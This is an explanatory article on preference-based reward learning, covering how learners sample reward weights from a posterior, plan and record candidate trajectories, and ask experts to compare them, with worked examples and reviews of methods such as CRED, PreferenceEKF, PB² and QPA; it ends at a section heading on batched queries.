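# Showing experts candidate trajectories drawn from a posterior over rewards

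## Why show an expert recorded candidates instead of asking for a demonstration

Preference-based reward learning methods work out what a person wants from a machine by showing the person examples of its behaviour and asking which is better. Most of the research comes from robotics and simulated control, where people can often tell a good run from a bad one but cannot write a formula that separates them. The person who answers is the expert, and the program that asks is the learner. In one variant, the learner produces its own examples by drawing several guesses about what the expert wants and computing the best behaviour under each guess. It then records the results and shows the expert a pair of recordings.

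*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that delivers food across a street network without knowing how much its owner minds grass, asphalt or a longer trip. The robot might draw one guess in which grass hardly matters, so the best route crosses a lawn, and another in which grass is bad enough to justify a detour on paving. It plans both routes, shows them as arrows on a map and asks the owner which is better. If the owner picks the detour, the guess that grass is bad becomes more probable, and the next pair of routes can test another preference, such as how much the owner minds asphalt.

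### Putting numbers on a route

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a world that changes step by step. It has a set of states (where the robot might be), a set of actions (which road to take next), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The learner knows or can simulate all of these except the reward.

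A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete delivery run. To compare trajectories the learner boils each one down to a short list of numbers, its features Φ(ξ). For the delivery robot these are the length of the path and the distance covered on each kind of surface. Most of the work then assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

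The weights w are the reward parameters. Under this assumption, the learner can find out what the expert wants by estimating these few unknown numbers.

For their user study, Tung and colleagues set the true weights to −1 for path length, −2 for grass, −5 for asphalt and −0.1 for paving or concrete, then scaled the whole list to unit length. The unscaled weights are easier to use for comparing two invented routes, measured in hundreds of metres. The shortcut is 3 long, with 1 on grass and 2 on paving, so its reward is −3 − 2 − 0.2 = −5.2. The detour is 4 long and all paved, so its reward is higher, at −4 − 0.4 = −4.4. For an owner who minds grass no more than paving (weight −0.1), the shortcut has the higher reward, at −3.3.

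The learner's uncertainty takes the form of a probability distribution over w. Before any answers this is the prior; Tung and colleagues start from a uniform one, which favours no weights over any others. After some answers it is the posterior, and a single set of weights sampled from it is a draw. Bayes' rule links the two:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

A set of weights w gains probability to the extent that it made the expert's answer likely. Researchers usually assume that answers are independent given w, so the learner can multiply in one factor P(answer | w) for each answer.

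That factor needs a response model, an assumption about how an expert with given weights answers a preference query, meaning a set of trajectories (usually two) from which the expert picks the better. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, also called the softmax model:

P(expert picks A over B | w) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

With the grass-averse weights, the detour's reward is 0.8 higher, and the formula gives a 69% chance that the owner picks it. With the grass-tolerant weights, the chance is 25%. If the learner thought the two guesses equally likely beforehand and the owner picks the detour, the probability of the grass-averse guess rises from 50% to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.25), or about 73%. The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Doubling every weight would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise the 69% to 83%, so the overall size of the weights determines how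 reliably the expert is assumed to pick the option with the higher reward.

The same update can be seen geometrically. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which puts many kinds of human feedback into one formalism, treats a comparison under a linear reward as a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, with the weights that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other. For the two routes, with the other weights held at their true values, the boundary lies at a grass weight of −1.2, and an owner whose grass weight is more negative than that should take the detour. If experts never made mistakes, each answer would rule out all the weights that favour the rejected option. The Bradley-Terry model only makes those weights less probable, so one careless answer does not permanently rule out the true weights.

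### People who can judge what they cannot perform

The more familiar way to teach a robot is to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the expert's behaviour is close to optimal, which is hard to achieve on a robot with many joints. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli noted early on, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, that an expert may recognise desired behaviour that is hard to demonstrate.

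How hard it is to give a good demonstration depends on the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, with a joystick or with hand gestures, and then replayed the recordings on the robot. When the task was to pick up a peg and drop it in a bowl, 88% to 99% of replays succeeded. When it was to wrap a cable around a fixture, 58% succeeded after hand guidance, 53% after the joystick and 49% after gestures. Replays usually failed because the grasp slipped, the alignment was poor or the wrapping was unfinished, and seldom because the person had misunderstood the goal. This shows that people can understand a task and still demonstrate it badly, but Vanc and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge recordings, so we don't know how well the same people would have compared them.

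*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly. Fifteen people trained a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and clear of an obstacle. With one system they gave five demonstrations by keyboard; with the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose those quantities so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system, but the human teachers judged that the robot trained partly on comparisons did the task better, and they said they would rather use that system again. Many had struggled with the controls. In many cases the robot trained on demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal, because the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that staying away scored higher than reaching the goal.

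Participants did not rate the comparison system as significantly easier, though. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each query, and one found the purpose of the queries hard to work out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a similar split on a standard workload questionnaire. People who answered preference queries rated physical demand at 3.8, against 31.7 for a separate group who corrected the robot by moving its arm. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but with 12 people in each group that difference could easily be chance, and most of it disappears once physical demand is left out. Comparing trajectories takes less physical effort than correcting the robot by hand, but the evidence that it takes less mental effort is much weaker.

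Demonstrations can mislead even when they are easy to give, as with driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked whether people want to be driven the way they drive. Fifteen students drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles, including a disguised version of their own. Overall they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, so a learner that copied their driving would not have given them the ride they wanted. On each task at least 80% favoured the style they believed was theirs, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified it.

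The sample was small, and the effect was significant on only two of the four driving tasks. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, reviewed the research and found it inconclusive, with some studies reporting that drivers do like a car that drives like them. So the evidence doesn't establish a general rule that people want something tamer than what they do. But the case for showing candidates rests only on the narrower point that a demonstration is evidence of what someone does, and inferring what they want from it requires an extra assumption. Comparing candidates lets people express what they want directly, though only among the options shown. For example, Basu and colleagues learned which of four styles people liked best, but people might have preferred a fifth.

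An expert can pick the better of two recorded candidates without the numerical scale needed to score each one out of ten. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) argues that people find it difficult to put a reward value even on a demonstration in front of them.

The reason to record the candidates first is safety. A guess about the reward may be badly wrong, and the behaviour that is best under that guess may be dangerous to carry out next to a person. Merker and colleagues therefore showed their queries in simulation. They decided against running trajectories on the real robot behind a safety filter because the expert would then see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models trained on such data tend to overrate the behaviour that people reject.

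### At most one bit per answer

The drawback of comparisons is that each answer gives the learner little information. A choice between two options can remove at most one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, give the example of comparing a car that speeds up at an intersection with one that slows down. However much thought the expert puts into the answer, it can't provide more than one bit. Real answers provide less. In the lawn example, with the two guesses equally likely, the owner's choice removes about 0.15 bit on average, because the response model allows a substantial chance of error.

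A demonstration has no such limit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats a demonstration as an implicit choice from all possible trajectories, and a choice from such a large set can convey a lot of information. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration was roughly as useful as 10 to 25 comparisons. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner's estimate was as close to the true weights as it was after 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a simulated Fetch arm. The 10-to-25 figure is generous because the demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true reward. Even so, three demonstrations helped less than one on the Fetch arm, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of producing good ones there.

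Demonstrations and comparisons work well together. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under the softmax model of demonstrations, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because the comparisons can be chosen using what the demonstrations revealed. So if a usable demonstration is available, it makes sense to collect it first and use comparisons to clarify what it left uncertain. Otherwise, all the feedback must come from comparisons, and since each answer provides at most one bit of information, the choice of which pair to show matters a great deal.

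### Shown to the expert, or kept in the computer

Some methods also sample rewards from the posterior and simulate how someone with each reward would behave, but never show the expert the result. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses these simulations to choose the starting state from which a human demonstration would teach the learner the most. For each possible start, the method takes samples from the posterior, simulates the trajectory an expert with those preferences might produce, and estimates how much the learner would gain from seeing it. The expert then performs a real demonstration from the chosen state.

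In preference learning, the expert judges sampled trajectories, so each one should make a guess about the reward visible to the expert. The best trajectory under that guess is a natural choice. Bajgar and colleagues instead use trajectories to forecast what a fallible human would do, so they simulate an expert who sometimes errs. They grant that comparisons, though less informative per query, are useful where people find it difficult to give good demonstrations.

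### The procedure

Systems differ in when they generate candidate trajectories. Tung and colleagues plan new ones in every round. For their simulations, Merker and colleagues built a pool of 50,000 trajectories in advance and picked every query from it. This saves planning time but limits the queries to trajectories in the pool.

1. **Sample.** Draw several sets of reward parameters from the posterior, or from the prior in the first round. Tung and colleagues draw a large batch and keep a smaller number that point in very different directions.
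2. **Plan.** For each draw, find the trajectory with the highest reward under it, for example by reinforcement learning or by optimising the path directly.
3. **Record.** Run each plan, normally in a simulator, and store the states, actions and features along with something the expert can look at.
4. **Select.** Score the possible pairs with a selection rule, such as the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward parameters, and keep the best pair.
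5. **Present.** Show the two recordings to the expert and take the answer.
6. **Update.** Apply Bayes' rule with the response model to get the new posterior.
7. **Check.** Test how well the learned reward matches what the expert wants, then stop or go back to sampling.

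## Drawing reward parameters from the posterior

In the delivery example, the learner had only two guesses about the grass weight, and Bayes' rule gave them probabilities of 73% and 27%. A biased coin is enough to draw from that posterior. A real learner has several weights, each of which can take any value in a continuous range. It can still calculate how much more probable one set of weights is than another, but finding the probability of either would require adding up prior times likelihood over every possible set, and that total rarely has a formula. Sampling methods produce draws without computing the total.

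### Metropolis sampling for linear rewards

The Metropolis algorithm is a random walk through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start from any weights w that the prior allows.
2. Propose new weights w′ by adding a small random step to w.
3. Multiply the prior probability of w′ by the probability that an expert with those weights would have given each of the answers so far. Do the same for w, and divide the first product by the second.
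4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to w′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at w.
5. Record the current weights, whether or not the walk moved, and return to step 2.

The unknown total would divide both products in step 3, so it cancels. If the expert gave a demonstration beforehand, it adds a factor to each product, as in the APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues.

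Suppose the walk can move only between the grass-averse and grass-tolerant guesses, and the owner has picked the detour. The response model gives that answer a probability of 69% under the averse guess and 25% under the tolerant one. The walk always accepts a move from the tolerant guess to the averse one, and it accepts the reverse move with probability 0.25 / 0.69, or 0.36. In the long run it spends 73% of its steps on the averse guess, the same figure Bayes' rule gave. If the owner picks the detour a second time, the probability of accepting the reverse move falls to 0.36² = 0.13, and the share of steps spent on the averse guess rises to 88%.

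The early steps depend on where the walk began, so users discard them. Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so users often keep only every tenth or twentieth step. Choosing the size of the random step is harder. If the steps are tiny, the walk takes very long to cross the posterior, and if they are large, the algorithm rejects nearly every proposal. *A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints* (2024), which deals with space missions, describes the usual remedy, adaptive Metropolis, which tunes its proposals using the history of the walk.

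Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use adaptive Metropolis to draw 1,000 sets of weights at a time. To speed up sampling, they replace the Bradley-Terry probability with a simpler function that equals 1 if w favours the option the expert picked and exp(−gap) if w favours the other, where the gap is the difference in reward. For the lawn example, this gives a ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.36 under the exact model. The simpler function doesn't distinguish between weights that barely favour the expert's choice and weights that strongly favour it. Even with the faster sampling, rerunning the sampler and the search for the next query after every answer can keep a person waiting, so Biyik and colleagues collect answers in batches, usually of ten.

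### Why the weights need a limit on their length

Lengthening the weight vector w makes the assumed expert more reliable but doesn't change which route is better. If some w agrees with every answer so far, a longer w in the same direction therefore fits the answers even better, and under a flat prior over weights of any length, the walk would drift outwards forever. Draws that differ only in length would also add no new candidates, because they lead to the same trajectory.

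Bıyık and colleagues therefore allow only weights of length 1 or less. In the simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), the true weights had a length of exactly 1.

Fixing the length also changes the predicted chance that the owner picks the better route. In the delivery example, the unscaled weights have a length of about 5.5. Scaling them to length 1 shrinks the gap between the two routes' rewards from 0.8 to 0.15 and lowers that chance from 69% to 54%. A learner using the scaled weights would treat a fairly careful owner as answering almost at random, and would learn far too slowly. Bıyık and colleagues describe the standard correction, which is to multiply every reward by a temperature parameter β that the learner sets in advance or estimates together with the weights. In the example, β = 5.5 restores the original 69%.

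### Gaussian processes and learned features

A weighted sum can express some preferences only if it includes a large number of features. Bıyık considers a robot that plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear reward might need the distance to each target as a separate feature, whereas a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot. Bıyık's method models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so each draw is a function instead of a list of weights.

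After a comparison, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the method uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable reward function with a width set by how sharply the probability falls around that peak. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the answer to any comparison, so the method fixes the level by setting the reward of one arbitrary point to zero. Drawing samples also takes more computation than with linear rewards, because a Gaussian process needs fresh sampling for each trajectory the learner wants to score, whereas one set of linear weights gives the reward of every trajectory.

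Metropolis sampling can also use features learned by a neural network. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) train a network on recordings of Atari games, freeze all of it except the last layer, and sample only that layer's weights. The reward is then linear in the learned features. The learner sums these features once for each recorded trajectory, and testing a proposal then takes only a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 draws in five minutes on a laptop.

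That speed depends on learning from comparisons. To judge how likely a demonstration is under each proposed reward, the learner has to work out the best behaviour for that reward, which can take hours or days for a video game. An earlier paper on the method, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), reports typical settings of 100,000 steps, a uniform prior and a step size of 0.005.

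### Ensembles, dropout and PreferenceEKF

Sampling all the weights of a network is much harder. Even a small one with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Most researchers use substitutes for posterior draws:

- **Ensembles.** The learner trains several networks on the same answers, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Each trained network counts as one draw.
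- **Dropout.** The learner trains one network while randomly switching off part of it, and keeps doing so after training. Each random pattern counts as one draw.

Zhou and Biyik (2026) propose PreferenceEKF in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. The method builds on the observation that a network usually has far more weights than its task requires, so a learner may be able to track its uncertainty along only a few hundred directions.

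To find those directions, the method first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. A standard matrix decomposition then extracts the 200 main directions in which the snapshots vary. From then on the full weights θ depend on a list z of only 200 numbers:

θ = A z + θ*

Here A holds the directions and θ* is the last snapshot. The learner's belief about z is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. After each answer y (1 or 0), an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the belief:

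μ ← μ + K (y − ŷ)

The prediction ŷ is the Bradley-Terry probability at the current mean, and the gain K sets how far the answer moves the belief. The filter also shrinks Σ in the directions that the answer gives information about. The learner then samples z from the Gaussian and converts it into a full network, which takes very little time.

The filter replaces the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line around the current prediction. The curve is steepest where the two options look equally good, so answers to close comparisons change the belief most. Where the network is already confident, the curve is almost flat and the gain is near zero, so the expert's answer barely changes the belief even if it contradicts the prediction. Exact Bayesian updating would change the belief a lot in that case. The results were also sensitive to all three of the filter's noise settings.

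Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method put 60 questions to a simulated expert that made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. The researchers scored how well the draws predicted answers to 3,000 further pairs, averaged over the course of learning. PreferenceEKF clearly beat ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Its lead over sampling the last layer, the approach of Brown and colleagues, could be due to chance (p = 0.064). PreferenceEKF used 100 draws and the ensembles used five, but it stayed ahead when every method used five, so the extra draws do not fully explain its lead over ensembles.

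Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the expert picks the first option in about 70% of the pairs where the model gives that option a 70% chance. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods tested. On the Brier score, which also rewards confident correct predictions, it came second to an ensemble. Both results come from one walking task with three runs per method.

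The difference in running time was much larger. Learning took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, 355 with the Laplace approximation and 780 with last-layer sampling, and ensembles took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF saves much of this time by processing only the newest answer, while the other methods also reprocess all the earlier ones. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' computing budget to match PreferenceEKF's, ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still worked but was slower.

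None of the methods predicted crowdworkers' preference labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. In a separate test, they trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the average of each method's draws, and the policies performed about equally well. A learner that shows the expert one candidate per draw needs individual draws to lead to different behaviour, and neither experiment shows whether they do.

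### When ensemble members become nearly alike

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that ensembles fail at this. Their first evidence comes from a square arena where a simulated agent has to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. They trained an ensemble of reward networks in the standard way and gave each of three agents its own network to maximise. The reward maps were very similar and the agents' paths overlapped heavily, so an expert comparing two of these agents would have seen nearly the same behaviour twice.

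A plausible reason is that training pushes every member to fit the same answers, and nothing pushes the members apart where the answers don't determine the reward. A Metropolis walk that runs long enough has to visit all the weights that the answers allow. But the arena result is a picture of one task, with no measure of how similar the networks were.

The remedy in PB² is to reward agents for being different. All the agents share one reward network r. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises r. Each other agent i maximises

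r(s, a) + λ · 1[Rᵢ ≥ α R_ref] · log q(i | s)

A classifier estimates q(i | s), the probability that agent i was the one in state s. The logarithm of q(i | s) is 0 when the classifier gives agent i a probability of 1, and about −1.1 when it gives three agents equal probability, so an agent does better by visiting states the others do not. The bracket equals 1 if the agent's return Rᵢ (its total reward according to r) is at least α times the anchor's return R_ref, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.9, an agent receives the bonus only while its return is at least 90% of the anchor's. The weight λ was 0.25 for walking and running tasks and 0.5 for navigation. After each round of answers, the other agents copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stays off for about 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward.

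Driss and colleagues compared PB² with QPA, a method that trains a single policy on the best-fitting reward and draws its questions from that policy's recent behaviour. When the simulated teacher always preferred the segment with the higher true return, the two performed about equally well. The researchers then made the teacher answer at random whenever the two returns were within 10% of each other. On walker_walk, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, PB² reached a return of about 750 after 100 answers, compared with about 400 for QPA. Removing the bonus or raising λ to 1 lowered the result.

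The experiments used only a simulated teacher, which was assumed to answer at random when two segments have similar returns, even if the segments look nothing alike. A person may instead struggle with segments that look alike, even if their returns differ. The result shows that distinct candidates help against the simulated teacher's kind of error, but not how large the benefit would be with human experts.

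The agents in PB² are also not draws from a posterior. The bonus makes them differ in any way the classifier can detect, including ways the expert does not care about. Posterior draws differ where the expert's answers have left the reward uncertain, and those are the differences worth asking the expert about.

Driss and colleagues make a further claim, that sampling from an ensemble works no better than QPA. They tested a simple form of duelling posterior sampling, a method that compares behaviour from separate draws, by giving each agent its own ensemble member and no bonus. On the walking and running tasks it performed very similarly to QPA. Their results for the two navigation tasks are more mixed. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs, and higher is better:

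| Task | Answers | PB² | Ensemble sampling | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211.3 ± 58.7 | −320.5 ± 95.1 | −405.7 ± 164.6 |
| 2D navigation | 6 | −141.0 ± 48.5 | −167.9 ± 45.6 | −285.4 ± 160.3 |
| 2D navigation | 8 | −178.7 ± 70.7 | −214.3 ± 78.8 | −234.8 ± 154.9 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −126.5 ± 18.9 | −115.9 ± 14.0 | −112.1 ± 24.4 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 18.9 ± 3.6 | 30.3 ± 57.3 | 30.7 ± 37.0 |
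| PointMaze | 12 | 85.0 ± 45.3 | 72.7 ± 26.3 | 63.6 ± 55.0 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 132.2 ± 28.7 | 117.5 ± 70.6 | 116.4 ± 18.5 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146.1 ± 29.3 | 107.2 ± 75.2 | 110.6 ± 14.2 |

In the maze, ensemble sampling and QPA stay within ten points of each other throughout. In 2D navigation, ensemble sampling leads by 85 points after four answers and 118 after six, but the lead is gone by ten answers. With five runs and such wide spreads, the two early leads are only about 1.0 and 1.6 standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The claim therefore holds up in the maze and with ten answers in 2D navigation, but it is unproven for the smallest budgets, where the learner knows least and varied candidates matter most. Equal returns would not prove equal behaviour, since different behaviours can earn the same return.

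The benchmark by Zhou and Biyik also suggests that ensembles do not always collapse. Their ensembles learned much faster from queries chosen by information gain than from random queries (p < 0.001). If all five networks had been identical, every query would have had zero information gain, and choosing by it could not have helped. The networks evidently still predicted different answers to some queries, though they could do that without producing visibly different behaviour.

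### Checking that the draws differ

Comparing the weights of two draws can mislead about whether they favour different routes. Bıyık and colleagues measure how close their draws are to the true weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way. The same measure can compare two draws. The grass-averse and grass-tolerant weights have a cosine of 0.94, yet they favour opposite routes. Changing the asphalt weight from −5 to −1 gives a lower cosine of 0.75, but the preferred route stays the same because neither route crosses asphalt. The comparison is even less informative for neural networks, since swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the reward.

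Comparing what the draws imply is more useful. The learner can take a few hundred pairs of recorded trajectories and count how often two draws rank the two trajectories in a pair differently. It can also plan the best trajectory under each draw and score all of these trajectories under every draw. If two draws each give the other's trajectory nearly the same reward as their own, both predict that the expert is about equally likely to choose either one, so the expert's answer will hardly help distinguish the draws. The classifier from PB² can also serve as a test. If it cannot identify which draw produced a recording more accurately than chance, an expert is unlikely to see a difference either.

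The posterior should narrow as answers come in, so similar draws are not always a fault. One check is to run the sampler with no answers, which should produce draws spread as widely as the prior. Another is to test whether the draws predict expert answers that were held back. If the draws all give high probability to the same answers, and the expert contradicts those answers more often than the probabilities allow, the learner is overconfident and needs more varied draws before it plans the next candidates.

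## Turning each draw into a recorded trajectory

A draw is only a list of numbers, so the learner has to turn it into behaviour before an expert can judge it.

### Planning the best behaviour under a draw

If the learner can list every state, it can plan by value iteration. On a street network, the value of each junction is the most reward the robot can still collect on its way from there to the goal. The learner starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly updates them. To update a junction, it adds each outgoing street's reward to the value of the junction at the far end, and keeps the highest sum. Once the values stop changing, the robot follows the street with the highest sum at every junction.

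In the delivery example, the junction on the far side of the lawn has a value of −2.2, ignoring discounting. Crossing the lawn adds −3 under the grass-averse weights but only −1.1 under the grass-tolerant ones, so the robot takes the detour in the first case and the shortcut in the second.

Tung and colleagues planned their delivery routes this way but used different planners for their two other tasks. For a simulated lunar lander, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network controller by trial and error. For a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table, they used CHOMP, which takes a complete path and adjusts it to lower a cost. They subtracted the sampled reward from that cost.

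Reinforcement learning is the slow option because each new draw needs its own training run. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) name this training time as a limitation in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier paper on CRED. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) reduce it in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* by keeping a small set of policies and training them further as the posterior changes, instead of starting again.

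Bayes' rule uses the features of the trajectories the expert actually saw, so the update is valid even if a poor planner produced them and neither trajectory was the best under its draw. But a poor planner wastes questions when it produces similar behaviour for two draws that should lead to different behaviour, because the expert's answer then can't be used to distinguish those draws.

### Where to start, how long to run and where to record

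The two trajectories in a pair normally start from the same state. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, using the example of a system that must settle at a target. Even the best possible run from a distant start will lose to a run that begins at the target and stays there. The expert's choice then doesn't show how the first run compares with others from the same start.

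The start can still change from one query to the next. El Hasnaouy and colleagues choose each new start to explore states that earlier queries did not cover. They run the current controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from that start, then ask which did better.

Longer trajectories are harder to plan. Biyik and colleagues optimised both trajectories of a query directly, so the search had to set every control at every time step for both. For an arm with seven joints and 20 time steps, that is 280 numbers, plus the start state. They shortened their tasks to keep the search manageable.

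Most of this research records candidates in a simulator, where a bad run wastes only computing time. Lindner and colleagues assume that running a policy takes few resources, but acknowledge that this is not true in many applications. A learner that had to try every candidate on a real robot could record far fewer of them.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs neither planning nor recording. The method generates "imagined" trajectories by picking feature values at random within their feasible ranges. For the delivery robot, one might be 300 metres long with 100 metres on grass. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which may make them easier to compare. Some combinations of values may be physically impossible, though preferences about them can still help the learner. But the expert has no run to watch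 and must judge from the numbers, which loses the main advantage of recordings.

### Random runs, old runs and planned runs

The easiest way to generate candidates is to have a robot act at random. Biyik and colleagues built a pool of 500,000 queries for each task by taking random actions from a fixed start. The runs did not have to succeed, because comparing two bad runs still gives information about the weights, as long as the pool covers a wide range of feature values. However, Tung, Hayes and Roncone argue that such pools may not cover enough of that range in long tasks such as routing.

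A second source is the learner's own training runs, which many reinforcement learning systems store and sample for short segments to show the expert. As the policy improves, older segments stop resembling its current behavior. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with an agent crossing a square to reach a goal. Two common selection rules, random choice and ensemble disagreement, often picked segments from places the current policy rarely visited. Answers about those places may improve the reward model overall but do little to improve the policy.

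Hu and colleagues' remedy is QPA, the method that Driss and colleagues compared with PB². It normally draws queries only from the ten most recent trajectories. With a simulated expert, it outperformed two established methods on all six locomotion tasks. QPA also changes how the policy trains, but restricting queries to recent behaviour helped on its own. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store of trajectories instead.

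Recent behaviour is also limited, because it comes from one policy trained on one estimate of the reward. The third source, planning from posterior draws, gives candidates that are each best under some reward the answers still allow. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a learner that selects two policies before every answer and generates a new run from each. The planning is extra work that random and stored runs avoid.

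Planned candidates also fail to reveal some preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is teaching an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. If a $7 nonstop daytime flight is best under every plausible reward, every draw leads to that flight, so she has nothing to compare. The assistant never learns that she dislikes overnight flights, and may later buy her one because it is cheap.

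Mindermann and colleagues solve this by asking Alice to choose between reward functions that are deliberately wrong. Two of them leave out layovers, and one would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the second shows that she minds flying overnight.

### Pools recorded before the session

A learner can avoid making the expert wait by doing all the planning for its draws beforehand. In a driving experiment, Lindner and colleagues drew 200 reward functions from the prior, planned a policy for each and treated all 19,900 pairs as possible queries. Mindermann and colleagues did much the same with 100 reward functions and needed no planning during the questioning.

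Such a pool becomes outdated because it reflects what the learner believed before the first answer. Suppose the expert never errs and each answer rules out half of the remaining rewards. Of 200 rewards drawn from the prior, about six would still be plausible after five answers, and probably none after eight. Comparing two bad runs can still be informative, but fewer and fewer pairs differ in the way that is still uncertain. Mindermann and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing queries carefully became more important as the questioning went on. They think this is because a random query is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains.

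Lindner and colleagues tested how much it matters to keep planned candidates up to date. A simulated swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asked 20 questions and replanned its candidate policies 20, 4, 2 or 1 times along the way. The table shows the regret of the final policy, meaning how much less reward it earned than the best policy, so lower is better:

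| Candidates replanned | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2 times | 5.1 | 8 |
| Once, at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| No candidates, random questions | 11.8 | 15 |

Planning only once cut the running time from about 40 hours to 20 for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but it roughly tripled the swimmer's regret and raised the ant's more than fivefold. Four updates were nearly as good as 20 for the swimmer, though not for the ant. In this experiment the simulated expert rated single clips from a fixed exploration policy, and the candidate policies only helped the learner choose which clips to ask about. Out-of-date candidates therefore led to worse questions, but the experiment did not test how well they work as recordings shown to the expert.

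In a separate set of locomotion tasks, the simulated expert did compare clips. Adding clips from the candidate policies to the possible queries usually improved the result, but on one swimming task the learner did better without them.

A pool can also have gaps from the start, because different weights often lead to the same best trajectory and planning for randomly drawn weights produces many near-copies. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for filling these gaps. The method starts with the best trajectory for each feature on its own. It then repeatedly finds the weights that the current pool serves worst, judged by an upper bound on regret, and adds a trajectory planned for those weights.

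The method was tested on a vehicle with a limited turning circle and three competing objectives. With three trajectories added in this way, the cost of the best option in the pool was typically 8% higher than that of the true optimum. In a conventional pool of ten, planned for evenly spread weights, it was 16% higher. Both kinds of pool were then used to learn the preferences of simulated experts who never made mistakes. With the conventional pools, learning eventually stalled because some pools held nothing close to what the expert wanted. Larger pools had the same problem, and the extra trajectories slowed learning slightly.

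Another approach is to calculate the ideal query before considering the pool. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) place the two options on either side of the learner's best estimate, along the direction in which the learner is most uncertain. When the options are settings for a robot's controller, the learner can run both. With a fixed pool, it has to use items close to the ideal options, and choosing the nearest item to each option separately can produce a pair whose contrast is quite different from the intended one.

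### Asking in batches

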